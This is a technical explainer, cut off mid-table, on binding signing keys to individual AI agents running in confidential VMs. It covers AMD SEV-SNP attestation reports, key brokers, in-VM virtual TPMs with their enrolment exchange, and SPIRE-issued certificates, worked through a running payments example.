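The AMD rows follow revision 1.57 of AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), which defines the commands and messages that the chip's security processor accepts. A Linux kernel patch from May 2026 cites a newer revision, 1.58, for a command that deals with firmware vulnerabilities.

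The report ID seems suitable for tying a key to one running agent. It is a random 256-bit number that the firmware generates when it launches a VM and includes in every report about that VM for as long as the VM runs. The host has no control over the number. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for publishing the values a verifier should expect, accordingly uses the report ID to identify an instance and the chip ID to identify a group.

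The report ID is a random number, so somebody has to record which VM is agent 17 when the agent starts. The ID also isn't secret, so agent 17 can't sign a payment request with it. Unless agent 17 has a key, the payment service would need a new hardware report for every request. If the firm restarts agent 17, the new VM gets a new report ID, so a ban on the old one no longer has any effect.

Host data is weaker evidence. It is a 256-bit value that the firmware copies into the report without interpreting it. A firm could set it to the hash of agent 17's settings and build image A to run only with those settings. The report would show the payment service which settings the VM had started with. But the host could launch ten VMs with the same host data.

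The owner of a VM can also have the host pass a signed block to the firmware at launch. The block contains the expected launch digest, a policy and two labels, the family ID and the image ID. The firmware stops the launch if the digest, the policy or the signature is wrong. A firm that rents its server could sign one block for agent 17 and another for agent 18, with different labels. The cloud provider couldn't invent a label, although it could use the same block twice. In the example, however, the firm runs the server and would also sign the blocks, so the payment service gains very little.

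On Intel's hardware, the build-time register holds the equivalent of the launch digest. Christer and Rezabek describe a second kind of register, which records code and data measured while the VM runs. Like a PCR, a runtime register can only be extended. Image A could extend one with the agent's name or settings, and the reports of agents 17 and 18 would then differ. This method is only as reliable as the source of the name. The host supplies the owner and configuration fields as labels when it creates the VM, much like AMD's host data. None of these fields corresponds to AMD's report ID.

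Arm's personalisation value is meant to distinguish realms that start with identical contents, the same problem that agents 17 and 18 present. But the host supplies the value and can give the same value to two realms. CAEC's modified firmware improves on this by generating an identifier for each realm. Arm's equivalent of report data is a challenge field that software inside the realm fills in.

### Why the host can't write the report data

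Report data is the most useful field because the software inside the VM controls all 512 bits of it. The VM sends its request for a report through the hypervisor, which can drop the request but can't alter or replay it undetected. This is because the firmware puts secret communication keys into the VM's encrypted memory at launch, and the VM numbers each request and uses the keys to encrypt and authenticate it.

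The host can ask the firmware for a report about agent 17's VM, but the firmware fills report data with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host. A dishonest host therefore can't get a report that has both agent 17's measurement and a key the host chose.

A verifier that ignores two other fields in the report could trust a key that is no longer tied to one running agent. The policy field shows whether the VM allows debugging, which would let the host have the firmware decrypt the VM's memory, including any private key in it. The other field identifies the VM's migration agent, if it has one, which is a separate VM that can move agent 17 to another machine. AMD advises verifiers to check the migration agent's report too.

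If agents 17 and 18 shared one confidential VM, any software there with access to the security processor could fill in report data. The privilege levels help a little, because software can only request a report marked with its own level or a less privileged one. An agent at level 2 therefore can't obtain a report marked as level 1, where Omega's orchestrator runs, but the marking doesn't distinguish one agent at level 2 from another.

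### Keys that the processor derives

A VM can also request a key from AMD's firmware instead of generating one. The firmware calculates the key from a root secret and information about the VM, so the same inputs always produce the same key. This is useful for encrypting a file that the same program must read again later.

It might also seem a good way to give agent 17 its own key. Whether it is depends on the inputs, which AMD lists as follows:

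| Always included | Included if the VM asks |
|---|---|
| The root secret | Measurement |
| A privilege level | Family ID and image ID |
| Host data | VM policy |
| The owner's signing key, if there is one | Firmware versions |
| The list of optional inputs chosen | Security version of the VM's software |

The report ID is not in either column. Suppose agents 17 and 18 both request a key rooted in the chip's own secret. They run on the same chip with the same measurement, policy and owner. If the host also gives them the same host data, every input is equal and they get the same key. An honest host could separate them by giving them different host data, but a dishonest host could use the same value on purpose. **These keys separate images, not instances.**

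Derived keys don't always separate images either. The measurement is an optional input, so if image A's programmers leave it out, a VM running image B can get the same key by making the same request, provided the other inputs match. Programmers who use derived keys to protect data should therefore always include the measurement.

The firmware offers two other roots. The first is a secret that a cloud provider can install, derived from a seed it uses for all its machines. With that root, a copy of image A on another of the provider's servers should be able to derive the same key as agent 17, which is even worse for telling instances apart. The second root is specific to the VM, and the firmware generates it at random at launch unless a migration agent supplies one. Keys from a randomly generated root differ between agents 17 and 18, but the root disappears with the VM, so these keys have no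 clear advantage over one that agent 17 generates itself.

### Putting a key's hash in the report

The standard construction uses report data to connect a key to a VM:

1. The verifier sends agent 17 a fresh nonce.
2. Software inside agent 17's VM generates a key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The software hashes the public key together with the nonce and requests a report with the result in report data.
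4. The security processor signs the report.
5. Agent 17 sends the report and the public key to the verifier, along with a message signed with the private key.
6. Besides its earlier checks on the report, the verifier looks at the policy field. It then computes the hash itself from the public key it received and the nonce it issued, and compares the result with report data.
7. Finally, it checks the signed message with the same public key.

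Step 7 is easy to forget. Public keys aren't secret, so agent 18 could put the hash of agent 17's public key in its own report. The signed message in step 7 shows that the sender can use the matching private key.

After this, agent 17 can sign each payment request with its key, and the payment service can check the signature without another hardware report. This saves time because attestation can take seconds, as it did with Omega. Christer and Rezabek noted in 2024 that there was little research on how long reports take to generate.

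The hardware's attestation report shows only that software with image A's measurement put a certain hash into it. It doesn't show that the software generated the key or will keep the private half secret. A badly written program could accept a public key from outside and attest to it as its own, or write its private key to an unencrypted disk. The verifier has to know from reviewing image A that it does neither. So the claim "this key exists only inside agent 17's VM" depends on both the chip and the code that the measurement identifies.

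### A worked example with agents 17 and 18

The Agent Governance Toolkit is Microsoft's open-source software for controlling AI agents. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a standard form of name, and signs with Ed25519, a common signature scheme. Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), an architecture decision record, proposes tying the agents' signing keys to confidential VMs.

The proposal puts this hash in report data:

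SHA-256("agentmesh-attest-v1" ‖ length of agent name ‖ agent name ‖ length of challenge ID ‖ challenge ID ‖ nonce ‖ hash of public key)

As in the PCR formula, ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The fixed text at the start identifies the protocol and version, so nobody can pass off a hash made for another purpose as one made for this protocol. The challenge ID labels one exchange between agent and verifier. Each length is a two-byte number.

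The toy hash used earlier for PCRs, the remainder after division by 997, also works here. Suppose the verifier opens challenge 52 with nonce 640 for agent 17, whose public key has the hash 381. Without the fixed text and the lengths, the joined number is 1752640381. Its remainder is 123, which agent 17's report should contain. The other rows show the result when one input changes.

| Input that differs | Numbers joined | Result | What this prevents |
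|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 52 640 381 | 123 | |
| Agent name | 18 52 640 381 | 26 | Passing off agent 18's report as agent 17's |
| Challenge ID | 17 53 640 381 | 132 | Using a report from a different exchange |
| Nonce | 17 52 205 381 | 812 | Replaying yesterday's report |
| Key hash | 17 52 640 118 | 857 | Replacing agent 17's key with another |

In the last row, the host intercepts agent 17's genuine report, which contains 123, and forwards it with the host's own public key, whose hash is 118. The verifier calculates 857, which doesn't match the 123 in the report, so it rejects the report. The host can't change the report to match because it can't produce the chip's signature.

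The challenge ID adds the least. If the verifier never repeats a nonce, the nonce alone distinguishes one exchange from another. The ID probably helps most with bookkeeping, since a busy verifier has to match each reply to its nonce.

The lengths prevent a subtler mix-up, in which one report could fit two agents. Without them, the name "agent-1" followed by challenge ID "70931" gives the same text, "agent-170931", as "agent-17" followed by "0931". With lengths, the first version begins with a 7 and the second with an 8, so the hashes differ. An attacker would also need the same nonce in both exchanges, which makes the attack unlikely, but two extra bytes per field remove the possibility. The nonce doesn't need a length because the key hash after it always takes up the last 32 bytes, which leaves only one way to divide the text.

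This hash fills only half of the report data, and Microsoft doesn't specify what goes in the other half. Agents and verifiers from different companies would have to agree on what to put there, and zeros would be the obvious choice.

The hash also can't establish which running agent is entitled to the name agent 17. If the firm starts another copy of image A and names it agent 17, the copy can generate its own key, include that name in the hash with a fresh nonce, and pass every check in the table, because the hash ties the key to whatever name the firm configured. To detect the copy, an issuer has to record the first public key it accepted for agent 17, preferably with the report ID, and refuse a second key that arrives without explanation.

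It is unclear whether anyone uses the scheme. ADR 0010 was marked "proposed" in April 2026 and still was on 7 June, when the toolkit's online changelog had no entries yet. *Microsoft AI Agent Governance Toolkit*, a personal note about the software, mentions TEE keystores among its features. This is weak evidence of a working implementation, because the note describes version 3.3.0, from 27 April, one day after the date of the proposal. Microsoft also planned to develop the first phase with simulated reports and test on real confidential VMs separately, so even released code might have had little use on actual hardware.

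### Where the key comes from

ADR 0010 distinguishes between agent keys that originate inside the TEE, those that come from a vault after attestation, and those that sit in ordinary storage on the host.

| Origin | Who can hold the private key | What a second copy of image A gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated inside | Agent 17's VM | A different key | Somebody must register each new key |
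| Released after attestation | The vault, and every VM that meets its policy | Possibly the same key | The policy may not distinguish agents |
| Stored locally | Anyone who can read the file or setting | The same key, if it can read the file | Copying leaves no trace |

Microsoft rates generating a key inside the TEE as the strongest way to keep it in one place, but prefers releasing keys from a vault for production on Azure, its cloud service. One likely reason is that a key in a vault is still available after a restart.

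Key release relies on a key broker, a service that stores keys and hands them out only to environments that pass attestation. For agent 17 it could work like this:

1. The firm generates a key pair for agent 17 and stores the private key with the broker. It adds a policy that lists the required measurement, the oldest acceptable firmware and a ban on debugging.
2. Agent 17's VM starts and generates a temporary key pair, just for this delivery. It puts the hash of the temporary public key in report data and requests a report.
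3. A verifier checks the report and returns a signed list of findings, which includes the temporary key.
4. The VM sends the findings to the broker. The broker checks the verifier's signature, compares the findings with the policy, and confirms that the caller has ordinary permission to use the key.
5. The broker encrypts agent 17's private key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. Software inside the VM decrypts the key and can now sign as agent 17.

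Without the temporary key, the broker would send the private key to whoever presented the findings, and the host could read it in transit.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar system from the company's own product, a version of Kubernetes for confidential VMs. In its main example, a vendor licenses an expensive AI model to a customer and wants to prevent copying. The customer stores the model encrypted, and the broker gives the decryption key only to a pod that runs the right container image and start-up arguments.

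The company's product normally puts the protected boundary around a whole Kubernetes node, which runs many pods. All pods on a node have the same launch measurement, so a broker that checked only that measurement would let any pod fetch another's secrets. Agents 17 and 18 would have the same problem. Confidential AI therefore needed an identity for each workload that could go into report data. It couldn't take that identity from Kubernetes' control software, which might supply a false one, and the interface that starts containers doesn't represent pods.

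Even a check on the container image and its arguments identifies only what is running, not which copy. If agents 17 and 18 start with the same arguments, both qualify for the same key. If the arguments include the agent's name, agent 18 no longer qualifies, but a second copy with agent 17's arguments does. A broker can reduce this risk by recording the report ID of each VM that receives a key and not releasing that key again while the VM is running. The broker would need a reliable way to detect when the VM has stopped, and the host is a poor source for this.

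The firm in the example also writes the broker's release policy, so it could add a rule that gives agent 17's key to a program of its choice. To rule this out, the payment service would have to inspect the policy and be sure that the firm can't change it unnoticed. If the key is generated inside the VM, the payment service can check the binding itself. Generating the key inside the VM therefore seems the better choice for agents that handle other people's money, despite the extra work of registering it.

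### When a local key silently takes over

Suppose the firm chooses key release, and agent 17 restarts while the attestation service is unreachable. The broker won't release the key. A program written to keep running despite errors might load a spare key from a file and continue. If the payment service has the spare key on record for agent 17, the service will accept the signatures and nobody will notice a difference. But anyone who can read the file can now sign as agent 17.

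A dishonest operator can also cause the outage deliberately, and so defeat the protection whenever they choose. The host controls the VM's network connection, so the operator can block the attestation service and wait for the program to load the key from the file.

Microsoft recognises this danger. Its proposal requires the software to stop if an operator has made attestation mandatory and attestation fails, and to log every downgrade. But attestation is optional by default, because the toolkit must keep working for agents without confidential hardware. A hardware-protected key only adds a bonus to an agent's trust score, so an agent that falls back to a local key loses the bonus but may otherwise continue as before.

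The payment service shouldn't leave this setting to the firm. It can enforce the rule itself by accepting only public keys that appeared in valid attestation evidence and never registering a spare. In Microsoft's design, a policy for sensitive actions can likewise require a particular key origin. If the attestation service goes down, agents that are already running can continue because they still have their keys, but agent 17 can't restart until the service returns. Some invoices will be late that morning, which is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping agent 17's key out of a file.

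## Giving each agent its own virtual TPM

The host cannot access a key that agent 17 generates in its own VM, but agent 17's software can still read it. Someone who takes over the agent can copy the key and keep signing payments from another computer after the firm has shut down the VM.

The hardware report also covers less than the examples so far have assumed. Its launch digest, which they treated as a hash of the whole of image A, usually covers only the firmware that the VM starts with, as Loutfi (2023) explains in *Ubuntu Confidential VMs on Azure*. The operating system and the agent load later.

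A TPM helps with both problems. It can sign with a private key without revealing the key, and its PCRs can record each piece of software as it loads.

### Forty agents and one chip

The server already has a TPM chip, but the chip's long-term endorsement key identifies the chip, not the programs that use it. Like a certificate for the machine, this key would give all forty agents the same identity.

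The chip is also small. A draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) lists the following minimums for PCs, though servers often use the same kind of chip.

| Resource | Minimum | Consequence for forty agents |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs | 24 per hash function | Fewer than one per agent, and the machine's own start-up needs many of them |
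| Keys loaded at once | 3 | Agents have to take turns |
| Keys stored permanently | 9, of which the draft's example gives 5 to root keys and 1 to the platform | 3 left for the operating system and all applications |

More registers wouldn't solve the problem, because no register belongs to a particular agent. The draft requires no password for extending the PCRs that the boot process uses, so that start-up stays fast. Any program that can send commands to the chip can add an entry, so agent 18 could change a PCR used to verify agent 17, and its value would no longer match the one the verifier expects.

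Software can get around the shortage of key slots by storing encrypted keys outside the chip and loading them when needed, but loading takes time, and the chip is slow. *Remote attestation of confidential VMs using ephemeral vTPMs* (Narayanan, Carvalho et al., 2023) reports that a physical TPM took 262 ms per quote, or fewer than four quotes a second. If all forty agents needed a quote at the same moment, the last would wait about 10.5 s (40 × 0.262 s).

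### The keys in a TPM, and how to enrol one

A TPM contains secret random numbers called seeds, from which it derives its root keys. These include the endorsement key and the storage root key, which protects the keys that the TPM creates later. The TPM encrypts each new private key with a parent key, that parent with its own parent, and so on up to the storage root key. Only this TPM can decrypt the encrypted keys, so they can be stored in an ordinary file.

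The manufacturer issues a certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. The TPM signs its quotes with a separate attestation key, because the specifications require only that an endorsement key can decrypt, as a tutorial at broken-by-design.fr (2021) points out. A TPM can have several attestation keys. tpm2-software (2020), a project that maintains open-source TPM tools, describes using a different one for each party that checks the machine. Each party can then recognise a returning client without seeing the key that the client uses elsewhere.

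The certificate covers the endorsement key, while the attestation key makes the signatures. A remote party needs proof that both are in the same TPM. Two TPM commands, MakeCredential and ActivateCredential, provide it. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, uses them like this:

1. Software on the machine sends Keylime's registrar the public endorsement key with its certificate, the public attestation key and an identifier for the machine.
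2. The registrar checks the certificate and picks a random secret. With MakeCredential, it encrypts the secret and the attestation key's name (a hash of the public key and its properties) so that only the endorsement key can decrypt them. According to the manual page for Arch Linux's *tpm2_makecredential*, the registrar doesn't need a TPM for this.
3. The machine passes the encrypted package to its TPM with ActivateCredential. The TPM decrypts it and checks for a key with that name. As broken-by-design.fr's *TPM2_ActivateCredential()* explains, the TPM outputs the secret only if the caller has access to the named key. Otherwise the command fails.
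4. The machine uses the secret to compute a keyed hash of its identifier, and sends the hash back.
5. The registrar computes the same hash. If the two match, it records the attestation key as genuine.

Suppose an attacker submits a real TPM's endorsement certificate, which isn't secret, together with an attestation key from an ordinary program. The real TPM has no key with that name, so step 3 fails and the attacker never learns the secret.

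The exchange also proves the key's properties, according to documentation in Debian's source archive. The important property for an attestation key is that it can sign only data the TPM produced. Otherwise, an attacker could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it like any other message.

A TPM with outdated firmware may be a risk even if its key is genuine. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) therefore describes how to check the firmware version while certifying an attestation key. Some newer TPMs can also have an endorsement key that changes whenever the firmware does.

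### The first virtual TPMs

*vTPM* (Berger, Cáceres and colleagues, 2006) presented a way to give every virtual machine its own TPM in software. The system ran on the Xen hypervisor, where a manager program in a privileged VM created one virtual TPM (vTPM) for each ordinary VM, with its own endorsement key and storage root key. When a VM sent a command, a driver on the manager's side added the number of that VM's vTPM. The VM couldn't set the number itself, so it couldn't reach another VM's vTPM.

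Each vTPM had two groups of PCRs. The lower ones showed the values in the physical chip, which had recorded the hypervisor and the vTPM manager. The upper ones recorded the VM's own software. A remote party could therefore check both the VM and the layers beneath it.

No manufacturer can certify a newly created vTPM, so Berger and colleagues considered other ways to certify its keys. The physical TPM's attestation key could sign the vTPM's endorsement key, or sign its attestation keys directly. Either signature ties the vTPM to one machine, so the certificates become invalid when the VM moves to another. A local authority, such as a data centre's own certificate service, avoids that problem but provides no link to any hardware. Berger and colleagues also considered running the vTPMs on a tamper-resistant card and building on the certificate from the card's manufacturer.

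This arrangement depends on the hypervisor and the privileged VM. That is fine for someone who trusts the host's operator, but the payment service doesn't. The operator can read the vTPM's memory, copy its private keys and sign a quote with any PCR values. Carvalho (2023), in *Remote Attestation in AMD SEV-SNP Confidential VMs*, gives this access as the reason ordinary vTPMs aren't safe for confidential VMs.

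The operator can cheat even without copying a key, because the VM's commands to the vTPM pass through the hypervisor. In the earlier toy example, the PCR held 200 after the hypervisor loaded, and extending it with image A's measurement, 305, changed it to 905. Suppose agent 17's VM loads image B and asks the vTPM to extend the register with 731. The operator changes 731 to 305 before the command reaches the vTPM, so the register ends at 905 and a genuine quote shows image A.

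### A virtual TPM inside agent 17's VM

Narayanan and colleagues moved the vTPM into the confidential VM, where memory encryption protects it from the host. The vTPM also needs protection from agent 17's own operating system, because it has to record what that system loads. They used AMD's VM privilege levels for this. A small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) contains the vTPM and runs at level 0, while the VM's firmware, Linux and the agent run at level 1 and cannot access the vTPM's memory.

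To use the vTPM, Linux writes a command to a page of the VM's encrypted memory and hands control to the hypervisor, which resumes the VM at level 0. The vTPM writes its response to the same page. The hypervisor can't read or alter either message, and it can block a command only by halting the whole VM.

The vTPM gets its identity when the VM starts:

1. AMD's security processor measures the VM's initial contents, including the SVSM and the vTPM's code.
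2. The SVSM starts first. The vTPM takes random seeds from the processor's random-number instructions, which the host can't influence, and creates an endorsement key.
3. The vTPM requests a hardware report with the hash of the public endorsement key in report data. The request uses a communication key that only level 0 can access, so the report is marked as level 0.
4. The vTPM stores the report where a physical TPM would keep the manufacturer's certificate.
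5. The VM's firmware starts, followed by Linux, and the boot process records the measurements of both in the PCRs.

Step 3 is the construction from the previous section, with an endorsement key in place of agent 17's own key and no nonce. According to *Zero-Trust vTPM for Confidential VMs* (Carvalho, 2023), the prototype uses SHA-512, whose output fills all 512 bits of report data. Without a nonce, the report can't show that it is recent. It doesn't have to, because a report from an earlier start contains the hash of an endorsement key that no longer exists. Nobody can complete the enrolment exchange with that key, and later quotes contain their own nonces.

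**The vTPM keeps no state between boots**, which is why Narayanan and colleagues call it ephemeral. A physical TPM stores its seeds in protected memory on the chip. A vTPM would have to store them in an encrypted file on the host's disk, and someone would have to check the launch digest and deliver the decryption key each time the VM starts. Even then, the host could supply an old copy of the file or start two VMs from it. Generating everything afresh at each boot avoids both the file and these attacks.

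However, agent 17's keys disappear when its VM stops. Somebody must register a new endorsement key after each restart, and data encrypted for the old vTPM must be recoverable some other way. Carvalho acknowledges that the lack of state may limit the vTPM's uses.

However, fresh keys are useful for telling agents apart. Agents 17 and 18 get different endorsement keys even though they start from the same image. Unlike the report ID, an endorsement key has a private half, so agent 17's VM can prove that the key is its own.

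Giving each agent its own endorsement key relies on good random numbers. A past fault in AMD processors made one random-number instruction return a constant. If that happened here, agents 17 and 18 could get the same endorsement key, and an attacker who knew the constant could calculate its private half. Narayanan and colleagues suggest mixing in a key derived by the security processor. That should keep an outsider from guessing the seeds, but it might not separate agents 17 and 18, because their derived keys can be identical.

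The other weakness is the amount of code at level 0. Narayanan and colleagues added only 1,500 lines to the SVSM, but they also included a C library, a cryptography library and Microsoft's reference TPM. They assume that the cryptography library and the reference TPM have no bugs. A bug at level 0 could be very serious because software there can access the rest of the VM. Carvalho ended the talk by asking how to improve isolation between the parts of the SVSM.

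### How fast the prototype was

Narayanan and colleagues compared their vTPM with the usual kind, which runs on the host. They ran each command 3,000 times and repeated the whole test three times. They also timed a physical TPM. All times are in microseconds.

| Operation | Physical TPM | vTPM on the host | vTPM at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the PCRs | 30,026 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Extend a PCR | 9,359 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
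| Sign a quote | 262,143 | 49.5 | 10.2 |
| Create a root key | 192,918 | 30.4 | 8.5 |

The times in the last two columns look too short. A command to the vTPM at level 0 requires a switch to that level and back. In the Omega tests, Bodea and colleagues measured about 10 microseconds for one such round trip, and this table shows an entire quote, including the signature, taking the same time. Narayanan and colleagues also write that physical TPMs are generally an order of magnitude slower than software ones, but in their table a quote takes about 25,000 times longer on a physical TPM.

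The vTPM times may actually be in milliseconds, though this is a guess. A quote would then take 26 times longer on the physical chip, which fits the remark much better. The unit hardly matters for the forty agents, because even at 10.2 ms each, forty quotes would take only 0.4 s one after another, and forty separate vTPMs could produce them in parallel.

### Who vouches for a vTPM's endorsement key

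Carvalho said in 2023 that the group was contributing its prototype to open-source SVSM projects. One such project is Coconut-SVSM, which started in 2022 and belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium. In *Updates on Coconut SVSM*, Garzarella and Steffen (2025) describe a vTPM as the project's first usable service. The vTPM works much like the prototype: it runs at level 0, creates a new endorsement key at each start, and has AMD's hardware include that key in a signed report. Linux runs at level 2.

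When Garzarella and Steffen gave their talk, the project was still planning its first official development release, and support for Intel's TDX was unfinished. They also demonstrated the SVSM unlocking stored vTPM state after a remote server checked its attestation. Stored state would let agent 17 keep its keys through a restart, but a dishonest host could then try to start two VMs with the same TPM identity. A firm that wants to use Coconut-SVSM should check whether the current version stores state, because that affects what a verifier can conclude from an endorsement key it has seen before.

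Intel's TDX doesn't have AMD's four levels, so the vTPM needs another place to run. Loutfi suggests a separate confidential VM. An earlier system, CoCoTPM, put the vTPMs of many VMs into one confidential VM, but Narayanan and colleagues object that this creates a central target. A flaw in that shared VM could expose the keys of all forty agents. Giving each agent its own companion VM would avoid this but bring the total to eighty VMs.

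Firms that rent servers usually get the cloud provider's vTPM. In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues examined the vTPMs offered by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba and concluded that using them required trusting the provider. Google's hypervisor managed the vTPM. On Microsoft's Azure, an attestation service issued a token that unlocked the vTPM's stored state. The researchers also complained that the providers had published very little about how the vTPMs worked.

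If a vTPM runs outside the confidential VM, AMD's chip can't attest to the vTPM's endorsement key, because the host can't put a hash of its choice into the report data. Relying on the key's certificate then means trusting the provider, whichever authority signs it. This arrangement resembles the local certificate authority that Berger and colleagues considered in 2006.

In December 2023, Loutfi announced another option for Azure, Ubuntu confidential VMs with a vTPM that keeps no state. Loutfi argues that the vTPM's measurements must be linked to the hardware's attestation, but doesn't identify in the announcement who certifies the endorsement key. A customer can find out whether the hardware's attestation covers the key by checking for the key's hash in a signed hardware report.

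| vTPM | Where it runs | Who vouches for its endorsement key |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, 2006 | Privileged VM on the host, or a separate card | The physical TPM, a local authority or the card's manufacturer |
| Ephemeral vTPM, 2023 | Level 0 of the agent's VM | AMD's chip, through the signed report |
| Coconut-SVSM, 2025 | Level 0 of the agent's VM | AMD's chip, through the signed report |
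| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, as Narayanan and colleagues described them in 2023 | The provider's virtualisation software | The provider |

Existing certificate software may not accept a hardware report in place of a certificate. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* lists three ways for Windows Server to accept a TPM: an administrator keeps a list of key hashes, the server checks a certificate chain, or the server accepts the client's claim without verifying it. With ephemeral vTPMs, the administrator would have to update the list at every restart, the server would have no ordinary certificate to check, and accepting an unverified claim would defeat the purpose of attestation. Narayanan and colleagues adapted Keylime by replacing its check of the manufacturer's certificate with a check of AMD's report, and left the rest of the protocol unchanged.

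### From AMD's root key to agent 17's signature

Agent 17 can create its payment-signing key in a vTPM at level 0. The enrolment exchange works for any two key pairs in one TPM, according to the Debian documentation, so the verifier can repeat it with the signing key in place of the attestation key. The properties in the signing key's name show whether the key can leave the vTPM.

The complete chain runs from AMD to agent 17's signing key.

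| Link | What the verifier checks | What can happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's root key to the chip's key | The certificates lead to the AMD root key that the verifier has on file | The host invents a chip key and signs any report it likes |
| Chip's key to hardware report | The signature is valid, the launch digest includes the expected SVSM, and debugging is off | The host leaves out the SVSM, so agent 17's operating system runs at level 0 and can get a report for a fake vTPM |
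| Hardware report to endorsement key | Report data matches the hash of the public endorsement key, and the report's level is 0 | Someone who controls agent 17's operating system runs a fake vTPM at level 1 and gets a genuine report for its key |
| Endorsement key to attestation key | The enrolment exchange succeeds | An ordinary program supplies the attestation key and signs false PCR values |
| Attestation key to quote | The signature and nonce are right, the log reproduces the PCR values, and every entry in the log is acceptable | The host replays a quote from before a malicious program loaded |
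| Endorsement key to agent 17's signing key | The exchange succeeds again, and the key can't leave the vTPM | The VM is in order, but the key that signs payments is somewhere else |

The third row has two checks because an attacker can get past either one alone. If the verifier ignores the level, an attacker can use a genuine report to make a fake vTPM look real. If it ignores the hash, an attacker can present a level-0 report from a different VM, or from an earlier start of the same VM.

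Besides the PCR values and the nonce, a quote includes the TPM's firmware version, its clock, and counts of resets and restarts, according to broken-by-design.fr. With an ordinary TPM, a verifier can use these counts to detect a reboot between two quotes. A reboot of agent 17's VM is easier to detect because the old attestation key stops working.

Someone who takes over agent 17 can still make the vTPM sign payments, but can't copy the key. Once the firm shuts the VM down, nobody can use that key again. If the key had been in ordinary VM memory, the attacker could have copied it and kept signing payments after the shutdown.

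The PCRs give a fuller record than the launch digest. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures programs and kernel extensions before they run and records the results in the PCRs. But IMA measures only files, so the record doesn't include prompts that arrive over the network. The record also doesn't change when an attacker exploits a bug to alter a program already in memory, and Narayanan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their security claims.

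Settings known at start-up are easier to cover. Image A could hash agent 17's system prompt and list of tools and extend a PCR with the result before the agent starts work. In the toy example, the register is at 905 after image A loads. If agent 17's settings have the measurement 120 and agent 18's have 264, the register ends at 841 in agent 17's vTPM and at 985 in agent 18's. If the payment service knows the expected values, it can then determine which settings each agent started with. But a second VM with the same settings would also reach 841, so the payment service still needs a record of agent 17's endorsement key.

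### When several agents share one VM

If the firm puts agents 17 and 18 in the same confidential VM, they also share its vTPM. The vTPM can still create a separate signing key for each agent and protect each key with a password. But it can't identify which agent sent a command, so the shared operating system has to keep agent 17's password from agent 18. If agent 18 gets the password, it can sign payments as agent 17.

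Separate boot measurements are no longer possible, because both agents run on the same firmware and the same kernel. Even the settings that load later end up mixed together if they go into the same register:

| Order of loading | Register after the first | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 17's settings (120), then agent 18's (264) | 841 | 793 |
| Agent 18's settings (264), then agent 17's (120) | 985 | 84 |

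A verifier checking only agent 17 also needs agent 18's measurement and the order in which the two were recorded. With forty agents, it needs the complete log. The log also grows each time an agent restarts, since software can't remove the old entries. A vTPM with only the minimum of 24 registers doesn't have enough to give each of the forty agents its own.

Omega gets around this by keeping each agent's measurements in protected memory instead of in the PCRs. *Parma*'s attested policy shows which containers may run in the VM, but not which one made a request.

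In the 2006 design, Berger and colleagues also let a privileged vTPM create child vTPMs, so that a VM that started further VMs could give each its own. An SVSM could perhaps do the same for containers, giving agents 17 and 18 separate PCRs and endorsement keys inside one VM. However, both agents' commands would reach level 0 through the same kernel. The SVSM would have to rely on the kernel to label each command correctly, so an agent that took over the kernel could use any child vTPM in the VM.

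This is another reason to pay for separate VMs for agents 17 and 18, which handle different clients' money. Each VM has its own vTPM, so an attacker who takes over agent 18's kernel doesn't gain access to agent 17's keys.

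## Issuing each agent a credential and checking it

Agent 17 can now prove that its signing key exists only inside its own VM, but checking the proof is a lot of work. The payment service has to follow AMD's certificates, replay a boot log and complete an enrolment exchange. The bank, mail server and document store that Agent 17 also calls would each need the same software. If the firm bought an Intel server, all four would need additional software because, as Mihalcea points out, Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own evidence format.

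Usually, one issuer checks the evidence and gives agent 17 a certificate that any service can check with standard software. The certificate should expire soon, because the evidence describes the VM only at the moment of signing. Services also learn less about the machine from a certificate than from a raw report, which can contain details specific enough to track the machine from one service to the next.

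### How SPIRE issues a certificate

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for naming running software, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes a SPIFFE name as a trust domain, which covers everything that one issuer vouches for, and a path within it. Agent 17's trust domain could be the firm and its path "payments/agent-17". The name goes into either a certificate or a signed token. Vega recommends certificates where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it.

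SPIRE has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a helper program on every host. The helper's official name is "SPIRE Agent", but it has nothing to do with AI agents, so "host helper" is clearer here.

The operator first writes a registration entry, which ties a name to a list of conditions called selectors. In Vega's example, a payments service gets its name only if it runs on an Amazon VM in a certain security group, in a certain section of a Kubernetes cluster, under a certain service account (an account for software), and from a certain container image. The rest is automatic:

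1. The host helper identifies its host to the server. This is node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, the helper presents a document in which Amazon vouches for the VM. On other machines, a TPM can provide the evidence.
2. The server checks the evidence and sends the helper the names that may run on this host, with their selectors.
3. Agent 17's process starts and asks the helper for its identity through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It doesn't present a password or key.
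4. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which container the process belongs to. This is workload attestation.
5. If the answers match a registration entry, the helper generates a key pair and asks the server for a certificate.
6. The server signs the certificate, and the helper passes it to the process together with the private key.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper fetches a new one before it expires. The main benefit comes from step 3, where agent 17 gets its first credential without needing a secret that someone could steal from a configuration file.

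Step 5 is a problem for the payment service, though, because the helper generates the private key. If the helper runs on the host, the host's operator can copy agent 17's key, which defeats the purpose of keeping it inside the agent's VM.

### Two copies, one name

If the firm writes a single entry that gives the name "payments-agent" to any process from image A, agents 17 and 18 both match and get valid certificates with the same name. A shared name is convenient for a website with twenty interchangeable copies, but here the payment service would again treat the two agents as one.

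To separate them, the firm has to add a condition that only one agent meets.

| Conditions in the entry | Agent 17 | Agent 18 | A second copy of agent 17 |
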